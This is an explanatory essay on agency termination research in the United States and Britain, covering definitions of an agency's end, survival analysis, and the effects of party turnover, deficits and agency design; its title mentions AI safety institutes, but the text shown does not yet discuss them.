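# Why government agencies survive or end when governments change, and what this implies for AI safety institutes

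## What counts as the end of a government agency

A government agency is an organisation through which a state carries out public work, such as inspecting mines, paying pensions or regulating banks. A new government inherits the agencies its predecessors created, whether or not it shares their purposes. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied which agencies last and why. They have explained survival by an agency's age, the features its founders gave it (a basis in law, a board, some distance from ministers or the president), and the politics and public finances of the day. In *Organizational Demography*, an encyclopaedia survey of this research, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) trace much of the disagreement among scholars to the lack of a shared definition of when an agency has ended.

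### Agencies, programmes and policies

A policy is a government's decision to pursue some aim by some means. A programme is a set of activities, with its own money and rules, that carries out a policy. An agency is the organisation whose staff run the programmes. In American law, the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal bodies make decisions, defines the word broadly. It covers every federal authority except Congress, the courts and the governments of the territories and the District of Columbia, even if the authority sits inside a larger one. A cabinet department and a bureau within it are therefore both agencies.

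Each of these can end while the others continue. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage, in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board inside the Department of Transportation (Lewis 2002, *The Politics of Agency Termination*). Much of the policy therefore outlasted the agency. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, expected the same result when Republicans proposed to abolish her department. She told Congress in 1996 that the great majority of its programmes would continue under any arrangement, because they were lasting duties of government (quoted in Carpenter and Lewis 2004, *Political Learning from Rare Events*).

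A programme can also end inside an agency that survives. Congress stopped funding Learn and Serve America, a school volunteering programme, in 2011, but the federal corporation that ran it carried on. Agencies also outlive the policies they were created to serve. The Federal Helium Reserve dates from the 1920s, when the United States wanted helium for a fleet of airships. Congress did not eliminate it until 1995, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010). The Tennessee Valley Authority began by dealing with floods, soil erosion and hydroelectric dams, and half a century later it was running nuclear power stations.

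### Abolition and its neighbours

Full abolition removes an organisation together with its work. The US Bureau of Mines came close to this in 1995. A new Republican majority in Congress denied it funding, and within three months the bureau had closed and more than 1,200 people had lost their jobs. The same Congress also ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. A researcher who counts organisations would record two endings, but one who counts only cases where the work also stopped would record at most one, the Bureau of Mines.

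In a merger, one body absorbs another or two combine. The Council on Economic Policy, founded in 1973, lasted a year before the Economic Policy Board absorbed it, an example The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* takes from Lewis's research. A transfer of functions moves work between organisations, sometimes to several at once. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, for example, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board and divided its regulatory duties among three other bodies. Renaming may change nothing but the label. A hollowed-out organisation keeps its legal existence but loses the staff, money, leadership or freedom that let it do its work. "Reorganisation" is a looser term. The Congressional Research Service's *Reorganizing the Executive Branch in the 20th Century* describes, but largely avoids, a broad sense of the word that includes any law that alters an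 agency's internal structure as a side effect.

Because these events overlap, it helps to track four things separately. Legal existence is whether some law or order still establishes the agency as a distinct body. Functions are the agency's tasks, whichever part of government is now responsible for them. Capacity is the people, money and expertise to perform those tasks. Independence is the agency's freedom to reach and publish conclusions without the approval of political superiors.

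| Event | Legal existence | Functions | Capacity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full abolition | Ends | End | Ends | Ends |
| Merger | Ends for at least one body | Usually continue | Carries over in part | Depends on the new parent |
| Transfer of functions | May end or continue | Continue elsewhere | May or may not follow the work | Depends on the new home |
| Renaming alone | Continues | Continue | Continues | Continues |
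| Hollowing out | Continues | Continue on paper | Falls | Often falls |

Scholars disagree about which changes to an agency count as its end, and Kuipers and colleagues link this to what each scholar wants to explain. Those who study political control treat every structural change as an act of the politicians in charge, so even a new name can count as an ending. In 1998, for example, the Dutch government renamed its air traffic security body Air Traffic Control the Netherlands, marking a shift from domestic to European work. On this view, one organisation ended and another began. Scholars who study institutions over long periods see the same event as adaptation, and count an ending only when the organisation no longer exists in any form. Kuipers and colleagues define termination as full abolition, merger, or a split into separate new bodies.

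Nearly all the statistics omit hollowing out. Carpenter and Lewis considered including agencies that budget cuts had left "effectively dead" but decided against it, arguing that such cases are rare, that they often precede legal abolition, and that a model of them would look much the same. They gave no count to show that such cases are rare. Their two examples, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, were both later abolished by law, but examples from a list of abolished agencies cannot show how many hollowed-out agencies still legally exist.

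### Statutes, orders and money

A statute is a law passed by the legislature. An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to the executive branch. It rests on the Constitution or on a power granted by statute, and the next president can revoke it. Heads of departments can also set up bureaus by departmental order. An authorisation is a law that establishes an agency or programme and defines what it may do. An appropriation is a law that lets the agency spend public money, usually for one year. Congress often funds programmes whose authorisation has expired, but an agency with a valid authorisation and no appropriation cannot pay its staff, which is how the Bureau of Mines came to close. Parliamentary systems have rough equivalents. In the United Kingdom, the statute is an Act of Parliament, which can create a body and define its powers. The House of Commons votes on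 departments' spending plans, called the Estimates, and Supply and Appropriation Acts give those votes legal force. Ministers can create or close many bodies without a new Act, either by administrative decision or by an Order in Council, a formal instrument that the monarch approves on their advice.

### Are agencies immortal?

For much of the twentieth century, scholars assumed that government agencies rarely end. The political scientist Theodore Lowi wrote that an agency's resources favour its survival, and that the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to continue. Kaufman (1976) tested this assumption in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* by comparing the units of federal executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973, more than four hundred in all. About 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 were gone fifty years later. He concluded that the assumption was broadly right,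 though agencies do sometimes end. The reviewer in Reason (*Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*) read his answer to the title's question as a plain yes.

Lewis reached the opposite conclusion a quarter of a century later. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the federal government's directory, which has an appendix of every agency terminated since 1933. From the manual he listed the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended before the last day of 1997.

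That is 59%. Lewis's article gives 62%, which does not follow from his own counts, and later writers have repeated 62% or rounded it to 60%. (He may have divided 251 by 403, the number of agencies in his data without the temporary ones, but this is a guess.) The Wilson Quarterly's summary correctly gives 59%. When Carpenter and Lewis cleaned the data in 2004, dropping temporary agencies, two courts and a few other entries, 398 agencies remained, of which 227, or 57%, had ended. A difference of five points does not affect the argument, but the gap from Kaufman's 15% needs explaining.

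Much of the difference between Kaufman's and Lewis's results comes from which agencies they studied. Kaufman started with organisations that existed in 1923, many of them decades old, so his list omitted weak agencies that had already failed, as well as every agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973. He also looked only at executive departments, where bureaus may be safer than independent commissions. Boin and colleagues add that many of the agencies he studied carried out core functions of the state, and that he readily admitted a bias "heavily in favor of continuity". Lewis followed agencies from their creation and included independent ones, but left out advisory commissions, multilateral bodies, educational and research institutions, and offices too small for the *Manual*. Excluding advisory bodies probably lowered the number of terminations he counted, since they end more often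 than most agencies, according to the studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed.

Kaufman and Lewis also study different periods, though the lengths are similar, at fifty and fifty-two years. Agencies founded after 1946 could be less durable than older ones. Lewis accepts that this is possible, since statutes created more of the early agencies, which would help them last. But he is wary of the idea because he suspects that people remember the early agencies that still exist and have forgotten ones that ended, such as the US Shipping Board and the Grain Futures Administration.

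Kaufman and Lewis also define the end of an agency differently. Kaufman recorded a death only when the boundary around a group of people had disappeared. Lewis, who gives his rule in a footnote and an appendix, starts from the *Manual*'s list of terminated agencies and removes those that only changed their name or moved whole into a larger organisation. The remaining agencies either disappeared with all their functions or changed in all three of name, location and function. In the second case, he writes, the agency has lost its organisational identity, although its staff and some of its work persist. He uses a matching rule for births. The National Archives and Records Service counts as new in 1949 because its name, location and duties were new, although it kept much of the character of the older National Archives. The Social Security Administration does not count as new in 1994, when it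 became independent, because it kept its name.

*Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, suggests that this rule may bias Lewis's findings towards high mortality, just as Kaufman's selection biased his towards low. Both points are probably right. The size of the bias in Lewis's findings is unclear because his article does not separate the 251 terminations into agencies that disappeared entirely and agencies whose staff continued their work elsewhere. Lewis acknowledges that the federal government seldom gives up an activity once a law has established it. The belief in immortality therefore still holds in a weaker form, as a claim about government functions, but under Lewis's definition it is false by a wide margin for organisations founded since the Second World War.

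### Measuring survival

Percentages like these are flawed under any definition of an agency's end, because a study has to stop before all its agencies have ended. Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical statisticians also use, accounts for this.

In an invented example, a researcher has records on ten agencies, founded in different years, up to a fixed date. One agency ends at age two, two at age four, one at age six and one at age nine. The other five are still open when the records stop, at ages five, seven, seven, twelve and twelve. Statisticians call these five records censored, because the researcher knows only that each agency lasted at least that long.

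It is better to keep each agency in the calculation for as long as the researcher could observe it. Excluding the censored agencies would leave only the five that ended, giving a mortality of 100%. Counting them as permanent survivors would give 50%, even though one of them is only five years old. At each age when an agency ends, the hazard rate is the number of agencies that end divided by the number still open and under observation just before. One minus the hazard rate is the share that survives past that age. Multiplying these shares together, age by age, gives the survival curve, which is the estimated proportion of agencies that last beyond each age.

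| Age in years | Open and observed just before | Ended | Hazard rate | Survival beyond this age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 = 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 2/9 = 22% | 90% × 7/9 = 70% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 = 17% | 70% × 5/6 = 58% |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 = 33% | 58% × 2/3 = 39% |

Seven agencies remained after age four, but only six are counted at age six because one was five years old on the closing date and left the calculation without counting as a death. The estimate for age nine is based on three agencies, so a single closure changes it a lot. Real survival curves are just as unstable at high ages.

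The same ten agencies also illustrate Kaufman's problem. A researcher who started late and listed only the agencies that had reached age five would miss the three that closed earlier. The researcher would count two endings among the remaining seven, a mortality of 29%.

Studies can be compared more fairly by counting endings per year of observation. The ten agencies existed for a combined 68 years and five ended, a rate of 7.4 endings per hundred agency-years. Lewis's data contain 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years, or 3.8 per hundred. The estimate for Kaufman is rougher. Lewis reports that Kaufman found 27 terminations. If those make up 15% of the 1923 group, the group held about 180 agencies, and the rate was roughly 0.3 per hundred agency-years. Lewis's rate is thus more than ten times Kaufman's, a wider gap than their overall figures of 59% and 15% suggest, because Lewis's agencies had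 on average only about fifteen years in which to end.

A separate group of agencies gives a result much nearer to Lewis's. Boin and colleagues traced the 63 federal organisations set up in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936, and counted mergers and splits as endings but not name changes. Sixteen still existed in 2007. Their data imply about 2.5 endings per hundred agency-years, with a survival curve that drops steeply for twenty years, then flattens. Nineteen lasted five years or less and twenty lasted at least fifty. Following agencies from birth evidently matters a great deal, but both this study and Lewis's also define death more broadly than Kaufman's, so the comparison cannot separate the two influences.

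Other countries may have lower rates than the United States. Glor (2013) compared studies of organisational mortality, after screening out partial and biased populations, and found the highest average rates in the American federal government. Kuipers and colleagues found that an average of 54% of organisations ended in the studies they reviewed, or about 1.5% a year, but they divided each total by the length of the study, which treats every agency as at risk of ending for the whole period. Lewis's figure would be only 1.1% by that method.

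Even when they account for censoring, the usual models assume that every agency will eventually end, and some may not. Lewis checked how much this mattered by assuming that the agencies still open in 1997 would last another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects of fixed features, such as creation by statute, became smaller but stayed statistically significant.

A survival curve can also test Lowi's claim that age protects agencies. If he is right, the hazard rate should be highest when an agency is new and fall as it ages. Under theories in which founders shield their agencies from later opponents, the hazard should instead start low and rise as the founding coalition dissolves. Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern, in which the hazard rises and then falls. Closing an agency is difficult and nearly irreversible, so politicians who are unsure whether an agency is failing or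 disloyal have reason to wait for evidence, which comes from rare events such as scandals or visible failures. Few agencies should therefore end right away, more should end as bad news accumulates, and those that avoid serious failures should become steadily safer.

In the American data the hazard starts above zero, peaks at around five years and then falls unevenly. A second bump at 28 years probably appears because few agencies that old were left to observe. Half of the agencies had an observed life of twelve years or less. The early peak may also arise because an agency's opponents need a few years to win power. Carpenter and Lewis controlled for whether the presidency and the House of Representatives had changed party since the agency's creation, and still concluded that the hazard rises before it falls.

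## How changes of party control affect agency survival in the United States

The change of party that Carpenter and Lewis controlled for is the most studied explanation of why American agencies end. This research measures political turnover separately for each agency. An agency has experienced turnover when the presidency, the House majority, or both are held by a different party than when the agency was created. Lewis calls such presidents and majorities "unfriendly". When Bill Clinton replaced George H. W. Bush in 1993, for example, agencies created under Reagan gained an unfriendly president and agencies created under Carter lost one. The measure excludes the Senate and changes of leader within a party. In Lewis's data, agencies had an unfriendly president in 46% of the years observed and an unfriendly House in 23%.

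### Why opponents would end an agency

The argument's premise is that an agency reflects its creators' preferences. Founders decide where it sits in government, how many political appointees run it and how close it is to the White House, and these choices influence what it does. Politicians who lost the fight over its creation still want to undo the result, and this affects how they judge its record. For example, congressional investigators looked into the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender to business, in 1950 and 1951. Both parties came to accept that outsiders had influenced its loans, but Republicans wanted to abolish the corporation, while Democrats wanted to put a single administrator in charge and require every loan to serve the public interest.

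Opponents of an agency also need an opportunity to end it. To abolish it by law, they need the House, the Senate and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The agency's supporters can therefore usually save it by controlling any one of these veto points (stages at which someone can block a decision). Annual appropriations favor opponents instead, because either chamber can refuse the money. A Republican Congress was therefore able to close the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, in 1995, while a Democrat was president. Republican leaders presented the closure as a saving, but many Republicans resented the office's move into subjects such as health care, which they thought lay outside its charter. The earlier Democratic majority had allowed that expansion.

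If all this is right, an agency's risk should rise when opponents win one branch of government, and rise most when they win both.

Lewis's weakest assumption is that an agency's later friends come from the party that founded it. In 1953 Ezra Taft Benson, agriculture secretary to the Republican president Dwight Eisenhower, closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and gave its work to two other services. Lewis offers this as a case of opponents coming to power. The bureau had annoyed members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts, and the conservative Farm Bureau Federation had long opposed it. But it was founded in 1922, when Republicans held the presidency and Congress, and its enemies included Southern conservatives, most of them Democrats, who objected to the racial content of a community survey in Mississippi. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation also began under a Republican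 president, Herbert Hoover, in 1932. Both bodies are too old to appear in Lewis's data, but his coding would have counted Eisenhower as a friend of both. If such errors are random, they make the estimated effect of turnover smaller than the true effect.

### How much turnover raises the risk

Lewis estimated the effects with a Cox model. Each time an agency ends, the model compares it with the agencies still open at the same age. If the agencies that ended were under an unfriendly president more often than those they were compared with, the estimated multiplier on the hazard rate for such presidents is above one. The method requires no assumption about how risk changes with age. Lewis also controlled for war, unemployment, the number of new agencies that year, the start of an administration, the party in power, and whether the agency was temporary, had a basis in statute, or had its own line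 in the budget.

In the simpler of his two main models, an agency's hazard of ending was about 68% higher under an unfriendly president. The published coefficients are logarithms of the multipliers, so the coefficient of 0.52 corresponds to a multiplier of e<sup>0.52</sup>, or 1.68. An agency with a 4% chance of ending in a given year would instead have a chance of about 6.7%. An unfriendly House majority raised the hazard by 30%, though this estimate passes only the looser of his two significance tests. Unified government, in which one party holds the presidency and Congress, almost doubled the hazard.

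His other model adds a term for a switch from unified control by one party to unified control by the other. Carpenter and Lewis later estimated a similar model on their cleaned data. The percentages below are converted from the published coefficients.

| Condition | Change in hazard, Lewis | Change in hazard, Carpenter and Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly president | +51% | +62% |
| Unfriendly House majority | −13% (not significant) | −27% (not significant) |
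| Unified government | +75% | +65% |
| Extra effect of a complete reversal | +112% | +200% |
| Republican president | +46% | +95% |
| War | +139% | +161% |
| One more point of unemployment | +7% | +21% |

These effects multiply, so a complete reversal raises the hazard to 4.9 times the baseline. Lewis reports an increase of 236%, apparently because he added the separate percentages. The baseline is an agency with a friendly president and a friendly House under divided government, a position that an agency created under unified government can never be in. It therefore makes more sense to compare unified control by the agency's creators with unified control by their opponents. Under their opponents, the hazard is 2.8 times as high on Lewis's coefficients and 3.5 times as high on those from 2004. His survival curves, which compare a reversal with the lower-risk baseline, imply that agencies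 facing a reversal are about 20% less likely to last ten years and 25% less likely to last thirty.

These multipliers rest on few historical cases. Between 1946 and 1997, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress only in 1953 and 1954. Every agency in the data that went through a complete reversal either began under Harry Truman, before Republicans took control, or began in those two years, before Democrats later did. When Lewis reran the model on the 247 agencies with usable budget figures, the extra effect of a complete reversal was no longer significant. The effect of an unfriendly president stayed positive, and significant by at least his looser test, in every version that measured turnover by party.

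The estimate for unified government applies even when the party that created the agency is in control. Under both sets of coefficients, an agency whose founding party still has unified control is at least as likely to end as one with a hostile president and a friendly House. Governments that can pass laws easily seem to close more agencies, whichever party created them. Republican presidents also closed more agencies regardless of who had founded them, which Carpenter and Lewis tentatively attribute to a preference for smaller government.

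Party labels are a crude guide to what politicians want, so Lewis repeated the analysis with scores that place presidents and members of Congress on a common ideological scale. A large ideological change in the presidency (one standard deviation above the average) raised the hazard of termination by 46% compared with a small one (one standard deviation below). The same comparison for the median House member showed an increase of only 4%. Closer agreement between the House and the president raised the hazard by 38%. When he included an interaction between these measures, change in one branch had no clear effect unless the other branch had changed too. This result fits the argument about veto points better than the party results do.

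### Learning about an agency

Politicians may also close an agency that they created. Carpenter and Lewis formally model their argument about waiting for evidence. In their model, the politician who set up an agency may find that it acts against her wishes or fails at its job. She rarely hears good news to offset this, because the best an agency can do is carry out the law exactly, and journalists seldom report that.

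Let Z(t) be the total political cost of the agency's defections and failures by age t, and let λ be the yearly cost of an average agency. The agency's excess cost is then

S(t) = Z(t) − λt.

The politician closes the agency the first time S(t) rises above C + W, where C is the cost of closing it and W is the value of waiting for more information.

Suppose an average agency costs her 2 units a year, C is 8 and W is 3, so the threshold is 11. After three years, a troubled agency has cost her 15 units, 9 more than an average one. She keeps it because the excess is below the threshold. In the fourth year, a scandal costs her another 6 units, which raises the total to 21 and the excess to 13, so she closes it.

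This rule produces the expected rise and fall in the hazard. The hazard starts at zero because a new agency has no record. It later falls because, once the worst agencies have crossed the threshold, most of those that remain are better than average and their excess cost drifts downwards.

The observed risk of an agency ending has roughly this shape, but the evidence for the early rise is thinner than Carpenter and Lewis suggest. In their most flexible model, which estimates each year of age separately, the odds of ending in year five were about twice those in year one, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in ten. The age at which the risk peaks is also uncertain. They put it at five years in their abstract and twelve in their conclusion, and their fitted curves peak somewhere between. They did not test whether closures come soon after visible scandals or failures, the prediction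 that would best separate learning from other explanations. Their controls for turnover would also miss the breakup of a founding coalition without a change of party.

### Deficits and divided government

Carpenter and Lewis found fewer agency closures when the federal budget was deep in deficit, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. An improvement of about $100 billion in the federal balance, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a roughly 50% higher hazard of closure. If conditions never changed, an agency's chance of lasting fifty years would be more than 15 percentage points higher under large deficits than under surpluses or small deficits.

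Their explanation is that closure costs money at first, which raises C in the model. The government has to pay severance and relocation costs, and supporters of closure may have to buy votes with spending elsewhere. Another body must also take on the work the law still requires. When Hazel O'Leary defended the Energy Department in 1996, she cited a Congressional Budget Office study of Reagan's earlier plan to abolish it. The study put the saving at $3.5 million, from eliminating her own office and staff.

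This is plausible, but there may be another explanation for the statistics. A government with money to spend may create large new agencies that absorb smaller ones, as when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four law enforcement bodies. Carpenter and Lewis tested this by controlling for the number of new agencies each year. The effect of the budget balance shrank in all three of their models. It lost statistical significance in the Cox model and was borderline significant in the other two. The timing of the deficits may also matter. The largest in the data came in the 1980s and early 1990s, and until 1983 presidents could also end agencies through reorganisation plans, without ordinary legislation. The loss of that power may partly explain why deficits appear to protect agencies.

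Higher unemployment raises the risk that an agency will be terminated, while larger deficits lower it, so hard times do not necessarily protect agencies. The 2004 coefficients imply that a recession that added two percentage points to unemployment and $100 billion to the deficit would leave the risk almost unchanged. Carpenter and Lewis had not expected the unemployment result, and suggest as an explanation that labour unions have less bargaining power when jobs are scarce.

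In Carpenter and Lewis's model, divided government also makes agencies harder to close, because an agency's defenders are more likely to hold at least one veto point and its opponents must offer them something in return. The higher risk of closure under unified government fits this account, but the result depends on measuring politics by party. When Carpenter and Lewis used ideological scores instead, the estimates pointed the same way but were no longer statistically significant. They also tested the gridlock interval, the range of existing policies that cannot change because some pivotal politician would block every alternative, and found no detectable effect on survival.

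### Federal programmes and the New Deal agencies

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell applied the same reasoning to programmes in 2010, comparing the party make-up of the Congress that enacted each programme with that of later Congresses. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, the study covered all 2,059 federal programmes that began between 1971 and 2003, and found that Congress was more likely to cut, alter or end them after control of Congress had passed from one party to the other. This matters for research on agencies because a programme can end without any change to an agency's structure. The finding also gives Congress a larger role than Lewis's models do, in which a change in the House alone had little effect. Congress can end a programme in an ordinary spending bill, which may be why changes in its membership have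 a clearer effect on programmes.

Programme terminations rose sharply in 1981, Ronald Reagan's first year, after Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate. Yet Reagan did not abolish any of the organisations that Boin and colleagues traced from Franklin Roosevelt's first term. These facts are compatible because the New Deal bodies that still existed when he took office had already survived several hostile governments, while the programmes were all ten years old or less.

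The New Deal organisations are a difficult case for any theory based on party turnover. Democratic presidents with Democratic Congresses abolished 83% of those that ended, compared with 45% in Lewis's data. More than half of the 63 organisations were gone within twelve years, before there was a Republican president or a Republican Congress. Some had been set up to relieve the Depression and lost their purpose as unemployment fell. Others were replaced by new organisations or ended because of the war. Boin and colleagues found that the hazard of termination was four to nine times as high under a Republican House, depending on the model, but the margins of error are wide and only some of these estimates are statistically significant. Republican presidents had no significant effect, which is the reverse of Lewis's result.

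Boin and colleagues were mainly interested in how agencies were designed. Lewis had concluded in a later book that insulated agencies last longer. In the New Deal group, the effects of several design features changed as organisations aged. Having a board or commission at the top went with a higher risk of ending at first and a lower risk after about six and a half years. Independence from any parent body also went with a higher risk at first, and with a lower one after about five and a half years. The estimates for closeness to the president conflict, so neither deserves much weight. On a five-point scale, closeness was protective for roughly the first four years and raised the risk afterwards. When Boin and colleagues recoded the scale into simpler categories, the pattern reversed, and distance from the president protected agencies only for the first fourteen years. Clauses that set an end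 date for the organisation had no significant effect, and some organisations outlived theirs.

Hostile governments cannot account for the turning points at four to seven years, because Roosevelt was still president. Something else seems to have been happening in the early years, although the timing is approximate because it comes from smooth curves fitted over seventy years. A new board with no department above it may have few allies until it has built a record and a following. Boin and colleagues conclude that an organisation's ability to adapt matters as much as its original design. Their statistics do not measure adaptation, so this is a conjecture, though it fits the pattern.

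### Problems with the estimates

Founders who expect to lose power have good reason to give an agency extra protection. If they do, the agencies most likely to face a hostile government are also the best protected, and the estimates understate what hostility would do to an ordinary agency. The opposite bias could arise if founders with large majorities win both strong protection and lasting support for an agency, because the effect of the support would then be attributed to the protection. In his 2002 article, Lewis controlled for creation by statute but not for boards or fixed terms. These biases are worse for estimates of the effect of design than for estimates of the effect of turnover, because national elections rarely depend on the fate of one agency. The New Deal study avoids some of the bias by comparing organisations that the same president and the same congressional majority founded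 in the same emergency.

Counting mergers as endings also makes it harder to tell hostility from reorganisation. Clinton's administration ended three agriculture agencies, including the Federal Grain Inspection Service, but other parts of the department took over their work. War more than doubles the hazard of an agency ending. Lewis attributes this to presidents rearranging agencies to mobilise, which has nothing to do with hostility to an agency's purpose. If new presidents also rearrange the agencies they inherit, reorganisation explains some of the effect of turnover too. Lewis controlled for the start of an administration, but a president can reorganise at any point in a term. Kuipers would stop describing agencies as living or dying and study "transitions" instead.

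Lewis argues that structure affects policy, so a bureau that loses its name, leadership and place in government may make different decisions even if its staff keep their jobs. That is a fair reason to study reorganisations. The estimates show that an unfriendly president makes an agency considerably less likely to survive as a recognisable organisation, but they do not show how often its work stops, because the models do not separate full abolitions from other endings.

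The remaining weakness of this evidence is its age. Lewis's observations stop in 1997, the programme data in 2003 and the New Deal data in 2007. A complete reversal of party control, the most dangerous condition for agencies in Lewis's models, has since become common. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers in 2003–2006, in 2017–2018 and again from 2025, and Democrats held them in 2009–2010 and 2021–2022. Researchers could now estimate the effect of a complete reversal from several episodes instead of one two-year government. The old percentages could be too high or too low for the present. The parties in Congress are further apart than they were for most of Lewis's period, which gives a new majority more reason to attack what its opponents built. But presidents can no longer use the reorganisation plans that made it easier to end agencies before 1983.

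## Agency survival under parliamentary government

Under parliamentary government, ministers come from the party or coalition that controls the legislature and lose office if they lose its support, so a government with a majority can usually pass the laws it wants. No separately elected president can veto them, and a second chamber can rarely do more than delay them. British governments therefore have little need for the reorganisation powers that American presidents lost in 1983, and even an agency with its own statute is vulnerable to abolition. The Broadcasting Act 1990, for example, replaced two British regulators, the Independent Broadcasting Authority and the Cable Authority, with the Independent Television Commission. In 2003 another Act replaced the commission with Ofcom, which also took over the work of four other regulators.

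If the American findings applied to Britain, British agencies would have short lives. O'Leary (2015) points out in *Agency termination in the UK* that every British government since 1945 has been unified by the American definition. Each change of party should then resemble the complete reversals that greatly raised the risk of termination in Lewis's models.

One of the main reasons for having independent agencies is to reassure investors that governments will keep their promises. A water company that invests in pipes for thirty years wants to know that ministers will not force its prices down once the pipes are in the ground. An independent regulator is supposed to provide that reassurance, but it can provide little if the next government can abolish it within a year. Political scientists call this the problem of credible commitment. It also suggests why a government might leave a regulator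 alone even when no law stops it from acting, because investors would notice and trust its other promises less.

Parliamentary government also exposes agencies to a kind of turnover that the American studies do not cover. A prime minister can move ministers between departments at any time, and a new minister may not be attached to what the last one built, even if both belong to the same party. British cabinet ministers who left their posts in the 2010s had held them for an average of 757 days, according to *Why sacking incompetent ministers like Gavin Williamson isn’t always a good idea* (Scott, 2020). At that pace, an agency would answer to about five ministers in its first ten years.

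### Arm's-length bodies from 1985 to 2008

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, tested the argument about commitment on 723 British bodies that work at some distance from ministers, including regulators, grant-giving councils, tribunals, publicly owned companies and expert committees. Britain has no official list of terminated agencies, so they searched the annual government directories for bodies missing from two consecutive editions. They treated these as possible terminations and checked them against parliamentary debates and newspapers.

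Greasley and Hanretty sorted the bodies into four groups by the public reason for keeping ministers at a distance. The first group regulates an activity and needs to seem predictable. The second makes decisions that should look free of party bias, such as awarding arts grants. The third supplies expert advice, and the fourth represents consumers or other interests, often without any delegated power. The researchers expected the first three groups to outlast the fourth, because abolishing them would damage the government's credibility, and they expected regulators to last longest. They also predicted more terminations under right-wing governments, heavily indebted governments, and governments whose politics were far from those of the agency's founders.

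The British bodies had 420 terminations in 5,713 agency-years, or 7.4 per hundred, about twice the rate in Lewis's American data. The comparison is rough because nearly half of the British observations are of advisory bodies, which Lewis left out, and because Greasley and Hanretty count mergers, splits and sales to private owners as terminations.

The table converts their main coefficients into changes in the hazard rate. (The intervals come from the coefficients, because the ones printed beside the hazard ratios seem to have been worked out on the wrong scale.)

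| Comparison | Change in hazard | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, compared with a representative body | −50% | −66% to −25% |
| Body meant to guarantee impartial decisions, same comparison | −27% | −48% to +4% |
| Expert body, same comparison | −24% | −43% to 0% |
| Executive body or non-ministerial department, compared with an advisory body | −46% | −58% to −30% |
| Government one standard deviation further right, at average debt | +19% | +6% to +32% |
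| One standard deviation more distance from the founding government | 0% | −11% to +12% |

An executive body has its own legal personality and usually its own staff. A non-ministerial department is headed by a board or an official instead of a minister. The effects of a body's form and function on its chance of ending multiply. If an advisory committee that represents some interest has an 8% chance of ending in a given year, a regulator set up as an executive body has a chance of about 2%.

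Regulators last longer than representative bodies, as the credibility argument predicts. The evidence that they last longer than bodies set up for impartiality or expertise is weaker because the intervals overlap, and Greasley and Hanretty do not claim to have confirmed it. The categories are also somewhat subjective. The two researchers coded every body separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest by discussion.

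A large effect of political distance was expected, but the estimate is almost exactly zero. The estimate is also fairly precise. The upper limit for a large ideological change compared with a small one is about 26%, so an effect as big as the 46% Lewis found for the presidency is unlikely, at least on this measure.

However, this measure places each government on a left-right scale using the words of its budget speeches, so distance can grow while one party stays in office and stay small when another takes over. The party in power also changed only once between 1985 and 2008, when Labour won in 1997. A null result from a single handover is weak evidence of what a more hostile new government would do.

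Greasley and Hanretty suggest three explanations. British governments may not build their preferences into agencies the way American politicians do, which would leave their successors less to undo. The two parties may hold back from closing each other's agencies for fear of retaliation, since each expects to lose office eventually and wants its own agencies to survive. Or agencies may adapt so much to a new government's wishes that closing them becomes pointless. In the last case, the agency survives by giving up some of its independence, but a study of terminations would still count it as a success.

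Their finding on debt needs more caution than their abstract suggests. Their coefficients imply that heavier government debt raised the hazard only for agencies between about three and seven years old, and lowered it for younger and older ones. Even at age five, a rise in debt of five percentage points of national income raised the hazard by only about 6% under a politically average government and about 20% under a left-wing one. These results do not clearly reverse the American pattern, in which fewer agencies closed when deficits were large.

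### Executive agencies and their ministers

In *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016), James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies, which Greasley and Hanretty had left out. These are units within government departments that deliver services, each with a chief executive and a set of targets. Ministers create them for efficiency rather than to constrain themselves. The study covered 1989 to 2012 and tested whether the risk of termination rose after a change of government, prime minister or departmental minister, and whether it was higher once the politicians who had founded the agency were no longer in charge.

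Their main explanation is that individual ministers want to make their mark when they take office, and terminating an agency that a previous minister created is one way to do it. Ministers were more likely to do this when the agency received heavy media attention, presumably because a closure that nobody notices does little for a minister's reputation.

An agency's performance seems not to have affected its survival. James and colleagues found no association between missing targets and a higher risk of termination, and the agencies that replaced terminated ones performed no better. This is hard to reconcile with Carpenter and Lewis's learning model, in which politicians keep an agency until enough bad news about it has built up. One possible explanation is that official targets are a poor measure of what ministers regard as failure, since a minister may care more about an embarrassing headline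 than a missed processing time.

Poor performance did contribute to the closure of some other British government bodies. The Office of the National Lottery, founded under a 1993 Act, was criticised by a parliamentary committee in 1997, and its head resigned in early 1998 after a libel trial between two competitors for the lottery licence. That April, the new Labour government announced that a commission would replace it. The Apple and Pear Research Council closed in 2003 after a critical review, but its industry had also been shrinking. Greasley and Hanretty describe both cases, in which poor performance coincided with another reason to act. Neither body was an executive agency, and two cases cannot outweigh a statistical result, but they suggest that performance can sometimes matter, even though good scores on formal targets did not save executive agencies.

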